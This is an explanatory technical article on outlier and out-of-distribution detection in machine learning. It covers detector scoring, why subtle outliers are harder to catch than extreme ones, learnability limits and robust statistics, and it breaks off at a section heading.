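# Outlier detection in machine learning: methods, and why subtle outliers are harder to detect than extreme ones

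## What counts as an outlier and how detectors are scored

Outlier detection, or anomaly detection, is the task of finding the items in a dataset that differ from the rest. Banks use it to find fraudulent payments, factories to find defective parts, and network administrators to find intruders. Machine learning systems also use it to check the inputs to a trained model. The detector scores each new input by how much it differs from the training data, and the system acts on the model's output only when the score is low enough.

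A model needs such a guard because an ordinary classifier cannot report that an input belongs to none of its classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an image classifier that has learned to tell cats from dogs and is given a photograph of an aeroplane. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class it knows. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. If the aeroplane produces a logit of 1 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", softmax returns 12% cat and 88% dog. The two probabilities always add up to 100% because there is no logit for "neither". Logits of −9 and −7 would give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. The classifier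 can therefore label a picture "dog" with fairly high confidence even when it has hardly any trace of either animal.

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. On average, the network gave its chosen digit a probability of 91%.

### A short history

People have discarded odd measurements since ancient times. Cerioli and colleagues (2011) recount that the Plataeans, besieged by the Spartans, left out the extreme readings when they estimated the height of the enemy's walls. Nineteenth-century astronomers looked for a rule for when to drop a doubtful observation, and twentieth-century statisticians supplied formal tests. Interest later spread to data mining, where Knorr and Ng (1997) looked for a definition of an outlier that would still work when the data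 fit no standard distribution.

Outlier detection has been linked to AI safety since 2016, when Amodei and colleagues, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed change between training and deployment among five research problems about accidents. They wanted models to perform well often in new conditions, and they wanted some signal when models perform badly. They worried in particular about learned safety checks, which can fail silently on the unfamiliar data they are meant to catch. Within months, Hendrycks and Gimpel published a simple detector and a set of standard tests, and referred explicitly to AI safety. More recently, *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calls the shift between training and deployment data a central research challenge, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists distributional change under its own heading among the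 ways AI systems fail.

### Outliers and out-of-distribution inputs

The most often repeated definition of an outlier comes from the statistician Frank Grubbs. In *Procedures for Detecting Outlying Observations in Samples*, Grubbs (1974) defines it as an observation that "appears to deviate markedly from other members of the sample in which it occurs". He says it may be an extreme but genuine product of ordinary random variation, in which case the analyst should keep it, or it may come from a mistake or a different process. Hawkins (1980) includes the second explanation in the definition, describing an outlier as an observation that deviates so much "as to arouse suspicions that it was generated by a different mechanism".

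Neither wording specifies what to compute. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) points out that someone has to quantify "markedly" and choose a measure of distance. Most of the disagreement between detection methods comes from the choice of distance. For example, two images can be close pixel by pixel but far apart in a neural network's features, the numbers it computes internally to represent an input.

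In machine learning, an input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source. "Outlier" describes how an input looks next to the others, so an in-distribution input can be an outlier and an OOD input can look ordinary.

A photo of a hairless cat is an outlier in a collection of cat and dog photos. Its skin and outline differ from those of nearly every other cat, so a sensible detector may give it a high score. But it is not out-of-distribution (OOD), because it came from the same kind of source as the other photos and "cat" is the correct label.

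Li and colleagues found the opposite case when they trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Every dog was OOD because the training data had none. But the training task didn't require the network to learn to tell dogs from cats, and its features for the two largely overlapped. A standard detector that measures distance between features did hardly better than chance on the dogs. People can easily tell dogs from cats, so whether an OOD input looks ordinary depends on the person or model examining it.

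Using only the input, a detector measures some kind of unusualness, and the user has to infer from that whether the input came from a different source. Li and colleagues think this inference is so weak for detectors built on ordinary classifiers that they call the whole approach misspecified. The hairless cat and the dogs show that no detector of this kind can always be right, but those two cases alone don't justify the stronger conclusion.

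Outliers also differ in degree. An extreme outlier differs greatly from the training data in many respects, while a subtle outlier differs in only a few. If the training data is images of cats and dogs, an aeroplane is an extreme outlier and a wolf is a subtle one. Benchmarks call extreme outliers far-OOD (far out-of-distribution) and subtle ones near-OOD.

Outside these definitions, the terms are used loosely. *SNAD* (2026), a report from the astronomy project of the same name, finds no consensus in its field on words such as anomaly, novelty and outlier. The project uses "outlier" for whatever an algorithm scores highly and "anomaly" for objects of scientific interest. One of its outliers was a binary microlensing event that had been listed in a catalogue of supernovae. In such an event, the gravity of a double star bends the light of a star behind it, making that star appear brighter.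 Most machine-learning papers use "outlier" and "anomaly" interchangeably, as do the sections below.

### Semantic shift and covariate shift

An input from a different source can show semantic shift or covariate shift. Semantic shift is a change in what the input is, as when it belongs to a class the model was never taught, like the aeroplane or the wolf. Covariate shift is a change in how the input looks that leaves its correct label the same, as in a blurred photograph of a cat, a cartoon of a dog, or a scan from another hospital's machine.

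Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes while P(Y | X), the probability of each label Y given the input X, stays the same. Under semantic shift, the set of labels grows, and the model cannot give the correct label for inputs from the new classes.

Semantic shift and covariate shift call for different responses. A cat-and-dog classifier should not label an aeroplane at all, but it should still label a blurred cat as "cat" if at all possible. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats semantic shift as the main target of detection. It describes detecting covariate shift as controversial, because doing so competes with the effort to make models work under such changes. The paper makes an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a developer may want the model to make predictions only on data just like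 its training data. Its general rule is that a detector should catch the inputs to which the model cannot, or should not, generalise.

Not everyone follows that rule. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, notes that some researchers count only new classes as OOD, while others include changes of style, context or domain. The choice of definition affects a detector's results. If a detector accepts a blurred image of a cat, that counts as correct under the first definition and as a miss under the second.

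A detector of unusual inputs cannot detect a change that affects only the relation between inputs and labels. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, this relation can change while the distribution of inputs, P(X), stays the same. Loan applications might look exactly as they did last year, with the same incomes and debts, while a recession has doubled the share of borrowers who default. Every application would get a low outlier score, but the model's predictions would still be wrong. Developers cannot simply assume that the relation has stayed the same. Amodei and colleagues call that assumption untestable because a system in use typically receives many new inputs and few or no correct labels for them.

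### Searching a data set and screening new inputs

Grubbs wanted to identify doubtful measurements in a finished data set. A detector that protects a trained model checks new inputs one at a time, after training has ended. Yang and colleagues reserve the name "outlier detection" for the first task and group the second under OOD detection and related tasks. Many of the same formulas work for both, but searching a data set has an added difficulty because the possible outliers are part of the data used to judge them.

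One of Grubbs's examples shows the effect. He tested fifteen residuals (the errors left over after a calculation) from measurements of Venus that a Lieutenant Herndon made in 1846. The lowest, −1.40, and the highest, 1.01, looked doubtful. With all fifteen included, the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 0.551. The low value lies 2.57 standard deviations below the mean, beyond the limit of 2.41 that Grubbs used, so he rejected it. Without it, the standard deviation falls to 0.401, and the high value moves from 1.80 standard deviations above the mean to 2.22. He kept the high value because it was still within the limit, but the low value had made it look less extreme by inflating the standard deviation.

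Developers who screen new inputs can define what counts as normal beforehand, using data they trust, but that data sometimes contains anomalies. Salehi and colleagues note that work on "anomaly detection" often assumes an unfiltered training set that contains a few abnormal items, whereas work on "novelty detection" assumes a clean one. A detector trained on contaminated data may accept similar anomalies later.

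### A score and a threshold

Nearly every detector uses a formula to turn each input into a single number, called the outlier score. It flags inputs whose scores exceed a threshold and lets the others pass.

Grubbs's test already has this form. He gives ten readings, in pounds, of the force needed to break a copper wire. Nine lie between 568 and 584, and the tenth is 596. His score for the highest reading is its distance from the mean divided by the standard deviation, which gives (596 − 575.2) / 8.70, or 2.39. If all ten readings came from one normal (bell-shaped) population, chance would produce a score that high in slightly more than 1% of samples. With the threshold at the 5% level, the reading is suspect, and Grubbs recommends an investigation. At the stricter 1% level, it would just pass. The level is the risk of rejecting a good observation, and the person running the test decides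 how much of that risk to accept.

The choice of score matters as much. Grubbs also applied the Dixon test to the same wire data. This test divides the gap between the two highest readings by the spread of nearly the whole sample. It gives 0.462, below the 5% threshold of 0.477, so it does not flag the reading of 596 as an outlier. Grubbs preferred the first test for a single outlier, but the two formulas measure different kinds of unusualness and can disagree on a borderline case.

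Grubbs derived his thresholds from the normal distribution, and he warned against taking the probabilities too literally when the data are not normal. Images and text are not normally distributed, and developers of machine-learning detectors usually set the threshold by experiment instead. They score in-distribution inputs that the model did not train on and choose the value below which, say, 95% of the scores fall. This method requires no outliers, which is useful because nobody has a representative sample of everything that might go wrong.

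Only the order of the scores matters for such a procedure. The digit classifier that gave noise an average confidence of 91% was still usable as a detector because it tended to give genuine digits higher confidence, even though 91% was absurd as a probability.

### Measuring a detector

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of an outlier detector. If one input in a hundred is an outlier, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. Researchers therefore use measures that treat outliers and in-distribution inputs separately. They label test inputs by origin, so inputs from another source count as outliers however ordinary they look, and the hairless cat counts as in-distribution.

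Yang and colleagues, like much of the field, treat in-distribution inputs as the "positive" class, so a "false positive" is an outlier the detector missed, rather than a false alarm as in medical testing. Hendrycks and Gimpel report some of their results twice, treating each class as positive in turn. The definitions below avoid the word "positive".

- **Outlier score:** the number a detector gives an input. Higher means more unusual. Many papers publish scores that run the other way, and multiplying by −1 converts them.
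- **Threshold:** the score above which the system flags an input.
- **Detection rate:** the share of outliers that the system flags.
- **False alarm rate:** the share of in-distribution inputs that the system flags.
- **AUROC:** the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random in-distribution input. Chance gives 50% and perfect separation 100%.
- **FPR95:** the share of outliers that pass as ordinary when the threshold lets 95% of in-distribution inputs through. Lower is better.

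Ten inputs to the cat-and-dog classifier, with invented scores, show how the measures work.

| Input | Source | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | Other | 0.95 |
| Lorry | Other | 0.85 |
| Hairless cat | In-distribution | 0.70 |
| Fox | Other | 0.55 |
| Terrier in deep snow | In-distribution | 0.40 |
| Wolf | Other | 0.30 |
| Labrador | In-distribution | 0.25 |
| Black cat | In-distribution | 0.20 |
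| Spaniel | In-distribution | 0.12 |
| Tabby cat | In-distribution | 0.08 |

With the threshold at 0.50, the system flags the aeroplane, the lorry, the fox and the hairless cat. It has detected three of the four outliers (75%) and raised a false alarm on one of the six in-distribution inputs (17%), the hairless cat. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but misses the fox, so the detection rate drops to 50%. Lowering it to 0.28 catches the wolf as well, which raises the detection rate to 100%, but also flags the terrier, which raises the false alarm rate to 33%.

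Plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUROC is the area under it. An easier way to calculate AUROC is to pair every outlier with every in-distribution input and find the percentage of pairs in which the outlier scores higher. Four outliers and six in-distribution inputs make 24 pairs. The aeroplane and the lorry each outscore all six in-distribution inputs, the fox outscores five and the wolf four. The outlier therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 87.5%. The detector that Li and colleagues tried on dogs had an AUROC of 53.7%.

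FPR95 is measured at a threshold that accepts at least 95% of the in-distribution inputs. Here there are only six, and accepting five would be just 83%, so all six must be accepted. This puts the threshold at 0.70, the score of the hairless cat. The fox and the wolf score below that, so two of the four outliers are wrongly classified as in-distribution, and FPR95 is 50%.

The same ten scores give an AUROC of 87.5%, which sounds respectable, and an FPR95 of 50%, which does not. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. FPR95 uses one threshold, which the most unusual in-distribution inputs determine. If the hairless cat had scored 0.45, FPR95 would have halved to 25%, while AUROC would have risen only to about 92%. A large test set reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

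The choice of which class to call "positive" affects FPR95 but not AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel show that swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, because the same pairs are ranked correctly. After the swap, FPR95 is the false alarm rate at a threshold that catches 95% of outliers, which in the table is 33% instead of 50%. Readers comparing FPR95 figures from two papers have to check which convention each paper uses.

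Both measures also depend on which outliers the tester chose, so adding more aeroplanes would make the same detector score better. For the aeroplane and the lorry alone, AUROC is 100% and FPR95 is 0%. For the fox and the wolf alone, AUROC is 75% and FPR95 is 100%, because both pass at that threshold.

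## Why extreme outliers are easier to detect than subtle ones

A detector trained on photos of cats and dogs will usually catch an aeroplane more easily than a wolf. The general argument for this has four steps:

1. A detector can use only the differences that change its score.
2. An extreme outlier differs from the training data so much, and in so many respects, that almost any score changes.
3. A subtle outlier looks ordinary on most scores, so its scores overlap with those of in-distribution inputs.
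4. Some other score might separate the two, but without examples of the outliers nobody knows which one.

In a photo, most of a wolf's visible features, such as its outline, fur and colouring, fall within the range for dogs. Its eyes are a better clue, because most adult wolves have yellow eyes and most dogs have brown ones. But many cats also have yellow eyes, so the clue is the combination of yellow eyes and a dog-like shape. A developer who has only cat and dog photos has no reason to check for that combination.

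Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observed this kind of overlap in a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. They compared distances along one of the classifier's features. Typical training examples were closer to in-distribution inputs than to outliers, but training examples far from the centre of the training data were closer to subtle outliers than to in-distribution inputs. A detector that compares each input with the training examples can therefore accept a subtle outlier because the outlier resembles an unusual training example.

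The second step is only a tendency, because some detectors give certain extreme outliers ordinary scores.

### How much overlap costs

Suppose the scores of in-distribution inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The outliers' scores have the same spread, but their mean is d, which is small for subtle outliers and large for extreme ones.

| Gap between the means (d) | Area shared by the two curves | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
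|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 76% | 26% |
| 2 | 32% | 92% | 64% |
| 3 | 13% | 98% | 91% |
| 6 | 0.3% | 99.999% | nearly 100% |

The AUROC column gives the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random in-distribution input. The outlier's score minus the in-distribution score is normally distributed with mean d and standard deviation √2, because their variances add. This difference is above zero with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For the last column, the threshold is 1.645. Since 95% of in-distribution scores lie below it, the false alarm rate is 5%, and the detection rate is Φ(d − 1.645).

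Reducing false alarms also lowers the detection rate more for subtle outliers than for extreme ones. If the developer cuts the allowed false alarm rate from 5% to 1%, the detection rate at d = 1 drops from 26% to 9%, while at d = 6 it stays above 99.9%. These figures are only illustrative because real scores are rarely normal, but whenever the two score distributions overlap, allowing fewer false alarms means detecting fewer outliers.

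### A limit on every method

No cleverer rule applied to the same scores can improve on these detection rates. This follows from a result that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933, which statisticians often call the fundamental lemma of their subject, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Neyman-Pearson lemma*. It concerns the likelihood ratio of an input x:

p_out(x) / p_in(x)

The likelihood ratio of an input x is its density under the outlier source divided by its density under the in-distribution source. Neyman and Pearson showed that, for a given false alarm rate, flagging the inputs with the highest ratios gives the highest possible detection rate.

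An example with invented numbers shows why. A detector uses only the background of each photo. Its developer accepts false alarms on up to 10% of dog photos.

| Background | Dogs | Wolves | Wolves ÷ dogs | Foxes | Foxes ÷ dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 60% | 2% | 0.03 | 1% | 0.02 |
| Garden | 30% | 8% | 0.27 | 80% | 2.67 |
| Field | 8% | 30% | 3.75 | 14% | 1.75 |
| Forest | 2% | 60% | 30 | 5% | 2.5 |

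If the outliers are wolves, the developer should flag forest photos first, because this catches 60% of the wolves and uses only 2 points of the 10-point false-alarm allowance. Flagging field photos uses the other 8 points and catches another 30%, for a total of 90%. Using the whole allowance on garden photos instead would mean flagging a random third of them, which would catch fewer than 3% of the wolves. Each setting's ratio is the percentage of wolves caught divided by the percentage points of false alarms, so flagging settings in order from the highest ratio to the lowest catches the most wolves within the allowance.

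For the two normal distributions, the likelihood ratio is e raised to the power dx − d²/2. This increases with x, so flagging the highest scores is the best rule, and 26% is the largest share of outliers that any rule based on x can detect at d = 1 with 5% false alarms. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma to OOD detection and notes that the likelihood ratio also gives the highest AUROC. A larger network or more training data cannot raise this limit, so the developer would have to measure something else about the input.

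Real detectors fall short of even this ceiling, because computing the ratio requires knowing the outlier source, which can't be determined from the dog photos. If the outliers are foxes, the best plan in the table is to use the whole allowance on garden photos, which catches 27% of them. A detector tuned to wolves would instead flag the forest and field photos and catch 19% of the foxes.

Developers don't know the distribution that outliers will come from, so they have to make an assumption about it. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses a substitute set of outliers. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) considers the case where outliers are spread evenly over all possible inputs. The numerator of the ratio is then the same everywhere, so the best rule is to flag the inputs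 with the lowest in-distribution density. This assumption is a natural default, but it suits extreme outliers far better than subtle ones, because an image chosen evenly from all possible arrangements of pixels will almost certainly look like television static, while subtle outliers, such as wolves among dogs, cluster close to the in-distribution data.

### One difference among ten thousand

A subtle outlier may differ clearly in one measurement and still get an ordinary score, because a score that adds up many measurements dilutes the difference. Suppose each input consists of 10,000 independent measurements, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for in-distribution inputs. The outliers are the same except that one measurement is shifted by 3.

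A detector that looks only at the size of the shifted measurement has an AUROC of 97%. Someone who doesn't know which measurement matters would more naturally use the total distance from the mean, which is the square root of the sum of the squared measurements. For in-distribution inputs, that sum averages 10,000 and has a standard deviation of about 141. The shift adds only 9 to the sum on average, which is small compared with the standard deviation, so AUROC falls to about 52%. With 10 measurements instead of 10,000, it would be about 85%, and with 100, about 67%.

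The developer could instead score each input by its largest measurement, ignoring the sign. But among 10,000 ordinary measurements, the largest is typically about 4 standard deviations from the mean by chance, so a shift of 3 standard deviations seldom stands out.

| Score | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the right measurement | 97% | 85% |
| Largest of all 10,000 | 56% | 11% |
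| Total distance from the mean | 52% | 6% |

The outliers are identical in all three rows, so the drop from 85% to 11% or 6% is due entirely to not knowing where to look.

An outlier that differs in many respects has a much larger total distance, even if each difference is small. If each of the 10,000 measurements shifts by just 0.3, any single measurement is almost useless for detection, with an AUROC of about 51%. Together, the shifts add 900 to the sum of squares, and total distance has an AUROC of about 99.999%. An aeroplane is easy to tell from a dog partly because many small differences add up.

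Measurements in real data are rarely independent. For example, neighbouring pixels in a photo tend to have similar values, so 10,000 pixels vary in far fewer than 10,000 independent ways. The same calculation applies, but with that smaller number.

### Outliers at an ordinary distance

In high-dimensional data, even in-distribution inputs are usually far from the mean. In the last example, they lie about √10,000, or 100, from it, and 95% of them lie between 98.6 and 101.4. An outlier can therefore be 100 units from the mean in a direction where in-distribution inputs vary by about 1, and its distance from the mean will still be typical.

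Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain how an adversary could exploit this to corrupt an estimate of the mean. "Extreme outliers" are easy to remove because they lie much farther out than anything else. The adversary does better by placing outliers all in the same direction at the usual distance, so that distance from the mean cannot identify any of them. If 1% of the data consists of points placed 100 units away in one direction, the mean moves by 1. In a clean sample of a million points, chance would move it by only about 0.1.

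Extreme outliers planted in a data set greatly increase the variance in their direction. In a clean data set, the variance is about 1 in every direction, though in a sample of a million, chance might raise it to about 1.2 in some direction. In the direction of the planted outliers, it is about 100. A computer can find the direction of greatest variance without knowing anything about the outliers, and each one is obvious once someone looks along that direction.

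Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, refined filtering, an existing procedure that relies on this trace. Filtering finds a direction in which the data vary too much, removes the points that lie improbably far out in that direction, and repeats until no such direction remains. They tested it on genetic data from Europeans. Earlier researchers had shown that plotting these data along the two directions of greatest variation reproduces a rough map of Europe. A small number of corrupted samples ruined the map, and filtering restored it. The method needed tuning, though, because a naive version often removed no outliers.

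The planted points are detectable because there are many of them and they lie in the same direction. Diakonikolas and Kane note that if the adversary scatters the outliers in random directions at the usual distance from the mean, it may be impossible to tell them from the rest. This hardly matters for estimating a mean, because the outliers' effects largely cancel, but it does matter for screening inputs to a model, because the model might mishandle any outlier that gets through.

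### Odd combinations, contexts and groups

Subtle outliers often combine measurements that are each normal but don't belong together. For example, when a car is in top gear, its engine speed and road speed rise and fall together. Suppose their correlation is 0.9, and a reading shows engine speed 1.5 standard deviations above average and road speed 1.5 below. A detector that checks the two speeds separately can't flag this reading at any reasonable threshold, because about 13% of ordinary readings are at least that far from average on each speed. But the gap between the two standardized speeds is 3, and it normally has a standard deviation of only 0.45. The reading is therefore nearly 7 standard deviations out on the gap, probably because the clutch is slipping.

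A contextual anomaly is a value that is ordinary in general but unusual in its context. For example, a heart rate of 150 is normal for someone who is running but alarming for someone who is asleep. This is also an odd combination, of a value and its circumstances, but the circumstances are often missing from the data. If a heart monitor does not record whether its wearer is asleep, the alarming reading and the harmless one are identical inputs with the same likelihood ratio, so no detector can treat them differently.

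A collective anomaly is a group of items that are unremarkable individually but strange together. For example, a thousand failed logins in a minute suggest an attack, even though a single failed login means little. Some groups are unusual only in their averages. If each outlier's score is shifted by half a standard deviation, the AUROC for single inputs is 64%. The average score of 100 ordinary inputs has a tenth of the standard deviation of a single score, so for a batch of 100 outliers the same shift is 5 standard deviations of the average, and the AUROC for whole batches is 99.98%.

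Testing inputs as a group can also help when the form of the anomaly is unknown. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) describes a likelihood-ratio test that compares an entire data set with a reference sample of normal data. The method estimates the anomaly's form from the data set itself by fitting a flexible model of how the two samples differ, which requires more information than a single input contains.

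Batches help less when the outliers are rare. If only one input in the batch of 100 is an outlier, the average moves by a twentieth of its own standard deviation, which is too little to detect. A batch test also can't produce a result until all the inputs have arrived, which may be too late for a system that has to act on each one as it arrives.

### What ordinary data can teach

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines mathematically whether a large enough training set can make up for the missing outliers. It considers pairs of sources, one for in-distribution inputs and one for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Detection is learnable over a collection of pairs if one algorithm, trained only on in-distribution inputs, gets arbitrarily close to the best possible performance on every pair as the training set grows.

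Detection is not learnable if the collection contains every possible pair. The longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves this both for AUROC and for average loss. For example, wolves and foxes call for different rules, but the dog photos are the same in both cases, so a million more dog photos wouldn't help to choose between the rules.

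That example relies on overlap, but Fang and colleagues also proved impossibility results for sources that never produce the same input. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened one of these results and disproved a more hopeful conjecture from the 2022 paper. Their counterexample uses a very simple family of rules, each of which accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. Suppose that ordinary inputs can be any number in that range except a single forbidden value, and that the outlier is always that value. The rule that rejects only the forbidden value is perfect, but any finite training set leaves infinitely many numbers unseen, and nothing distinguishes the forbidden one from the rest.

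The detector must then either accept unseen numbers, which lets the outlier through, or reject them, which rejects nearly all ordinary inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if outliers make up a share α of the inputs, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α) on every pair of non-overlapping sources. With 10% outliers, this limit is 9%, barely below the 10% error rate of accepting every input.

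Outliers are easier to detect when a gap separates them from in-distribution data. If every outlier is more than a known distance τ from every possible in-distribution input, a detector can accept inputs within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an outlier, and it rejects fewer in-distribution inputs as the training set grows. Garov and Chaudhuri define far-OOD (out-of-distribution) detection by this gap and prove that it is learnable. Fang and colleagues likewise conclude that detection is learnable for images when the outliers clearly differ from the training data in both content and style.

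The guarantee can require an enormous number of training examples. If the in-distribution inputs fill a ten-dimensional cube with sides of 10τ, covering it takes almost 4 billion examples, and each further dimension increases the number. Garov and Chaudhuri can determine the necessary number in advance only if the region the inputs occupy has a known maximum size.

In near-OOD detection, no gap separates outliers from ordinary inputs, so the detector needs another assumption. One option is smoothness, which limits how quickly the density of inputs can change from one point to the next. If the outliers' density is smooth, it must be low near any ordinary input, because it is zero at that input. The detector can then safely accept a small neighbourhood around each training example. Garov and Chaudhuri acknowledge that this in effect separates outliers from ordinary inputs again, so their positive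 result for subtle outliers partly restores the condition that made extreme ones easy to detect.

Reliable detection also takes more than assuming that the in-distribution inputs occupy a convex region, one without holes or dents. Under that assumption, a detector could accept everything that lies between training examples. This fails if, for example, the region is a disc with nearly all the inputs on its rim. Straight lines between points on the rim pass inside the disc, so almost every new input on the rim falls outside the accepted area, however many training examples the detector has. Garov and Chaudhuri therefore need the extra assumption that inputs do not pile up on a boundary in this way.

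These theorems describe the worst case, so they do not imply that a detector will fail on wolves. A single difficult pair of sources is enough to make a collection unlearnable, and real photos may be much easier to handle. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest this as one reason detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks. The theorems do rule out a universal detector, and Fang and colleagues advise designing different algorithms for different situations.

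### Whether subtlety belongs to the input

A critic could reply that whether an input is subtle depends on how it is represented. Salehi and colleagues point out that an input can be ordinary in its raw pixels but unusual in a network's features. The reverse also happens, as in Li and colleagues' network, where the dogs' features overlapped with those of cats. On this view, the wolf is hard to detect only because the developer has represented it poorly.

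In the example with 10,000 measurements, multiplying the shifted measurement by 100 before computing the total distance raises AUROC from 52% to about 97%, even though this only changes the measurement's units and the outlier is the same.

Scores based on probability density also depend on how the data is described, even when the density is exactly right. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) shows this using the change-of-variables formula. Suppose a machine cuts squares with sides anywhere from 0 to 10 cm, all equally likely. If the squares are described by side length, they all have the same density, so a detector that flags low densities would not single out any size. If they are described by area, the same detector would flag large squares. A square with a 10 cm side then has a tenth of the density of one with a 1 cm side, because a small range of side lengths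 covers a wider range of areas when the sides are longer.

The likelihood ratio stays the same whether squares are described by side or by area, because switching between the two multiplies the densities of ordinary and outlying squares by the same factor, which cancels. The Neyman–Pearson ceiling is therefore the same for every description that preserves all the information, and a description that loses information can lower it but not raise it. If some wolves and some dogs produce identical photos, no choice of features will separate them, because that part of the difficulty comes from the inputs and their sources.

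The rest does depend on the representation, but this helps a developer less than it seems to. Multiplying one measurement by 100 helps only if the developer knows which measurement has shifted, and multiplying all of them by 100 changes nothing. Choosing a representation means deciding in advance which differences should count as large, so the fourth step of the argument applies again. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* reaches a similar conclusion and recommends explicitly building prior knowledge into the detector.

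"Subtle" needs a definition that doesn't depend on the detector. If it meant getting a low outlier score, subtle outliers would be hard to detect by definition. Researchers avoid this circularity by sorting test outliers by content. Liu and colleagues, for example, count unfamiliar classes from the same kind of photo as near-OOD (out-of-distribution) and pictures from an obviously different domain as far-OOD. A detector could in principle do better on near-OOD images than on far-OOD ones, so the claim that subtle outliers are harder to detect can be tested.

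## Detection by distance, neighbours and isolation

The standard statistical detectors work on tables of numbers, where each row is an item and each column a measurement. They don't use neural networks, and some still rank near the top for such data. Some score an item by its distance from the centre of the data, and others by its distance from other items. The isolation forest counts how many random splits of the data it takes to separate an item from the rest.

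### Z-scores and masking

The z-score is the distance of a reading x from the mean, in standard deviations (s):

z = (x − mean) / s

Grubbs used this score for the copper wire. Many analysts skip his tables and flag any reading more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the readings follow a normal distribution, only about 0.3% of ordinary ones lie that far out. But an outlier in the data inflates the standard deviation, as one did in Herndon's measurements of Venus.

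Suppose a thermometer gives the readings 18, 19, 19, 20, 20, 20, 21, 21, 22 and 1,000. The mean is 118 and the standard deviation is 309.9, so 1,000 has a z-score of 2.85 and the rule does not flag it. A reading of a million would also score 2.85. If nine readings are equal and the tenth is higher by D, the mean is D/10 above the nine and the standard deviation is D/√10. The tenth reading is then 9D/10 above the mean, so its z-score is 9/√10, or 2.85, whatever the size of D.

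Shiffler proved in 1988 that no z-score in a sample of n readings can exceed (n − 1)/√n. A z-score above 3 is therefore impossible with fewer than 11 readings, and one above 4 with fewer than 18. Outliers distort the mean and standard deviation so much that their own scores look ordinary, an effect statisticians call masking.

The largest z-score possible among 14 readings is 13/√14, or about 3.474. *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples* (Chamness and Traylor, 2016) describes this limit in data from backup servers. The data included z-scores for how busy each disk was, in more than 45,000 groups of 14 disks, and no score exceeded 3.474. The team that supplied the data mistakenly attributed this to physical constraints.

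Several outliers together mask each other even more. If k of the n readings are equally extreme, none of them can score above

√((n − 1)(n − k) / (nk))

With two bad disks among 14, the limit is 2.36, and with three it is 1.85. This matters because the servers could survive two failed disks in a group but lost data at the third. Larger samples help slowly. Five equally extreme readings can each reach a z-score of 4 only in a sample of at least 86. (Chamness and Traylor give 55, but their formula allows only 3.13 at that size.)

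### The median as a repair, and swamping

The usual repair replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD):

MAD = 1.4826 × median of |x − median|

robust score = (x − median) / MAD

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD match the standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. For the thermometer, the median is 20 and half the readings lie within 1 of it, so the MAD is 1.48. The reading of 1,000 now scores 661, and the reading of 22 scores 1.35.

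*Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) compares estimates by their breakdown value, the smallest share of the data whose replacement can push the estimate arbitrarily far off. One bad reading can do this to the mean and the standard deviation, however large the sample. The median and the MAD withstand bad readings until these make up about half the data. But on clean normal data the median is less precise, varying more from sample to sample than the mean does. The MAD also fails when more than half the readings are identical, because it is then zero and the formula divides by it.

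Outliers can also make normal points look like outliers, which statisticians call swamping. Suppose a pump raises the water in a tank by 1 cm a minute. Readings at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 minutes are correct, but the gauge then fails and shows 0 cm at 20 minutes. A least-squares line through all seven points is almost flat. The failed reading lies only 1.1 cm from the line, while the correct readings at 0 and 5 minutes lie 2.5 cm and 2.9 cm from it, so removing the worst-fitting point would remove a correct reading.

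Rousseeuw and Hubert show a similar effect in a cluster of 47 stars, where four giant stars tilt the fitted line relating temperature to brightness. The giants then lie no farther from the line than some ordinary stars do. A line fitted only to the points that agree best with one another follows the ordinary stars and leaves the giants far from it.

Screening new inputs against clean reference data avoids both problems. A new thermometer reading of 1,000 has a plain z-score of 800 when compared with the nine ordinary readings alone.

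### Mahalanobis distance

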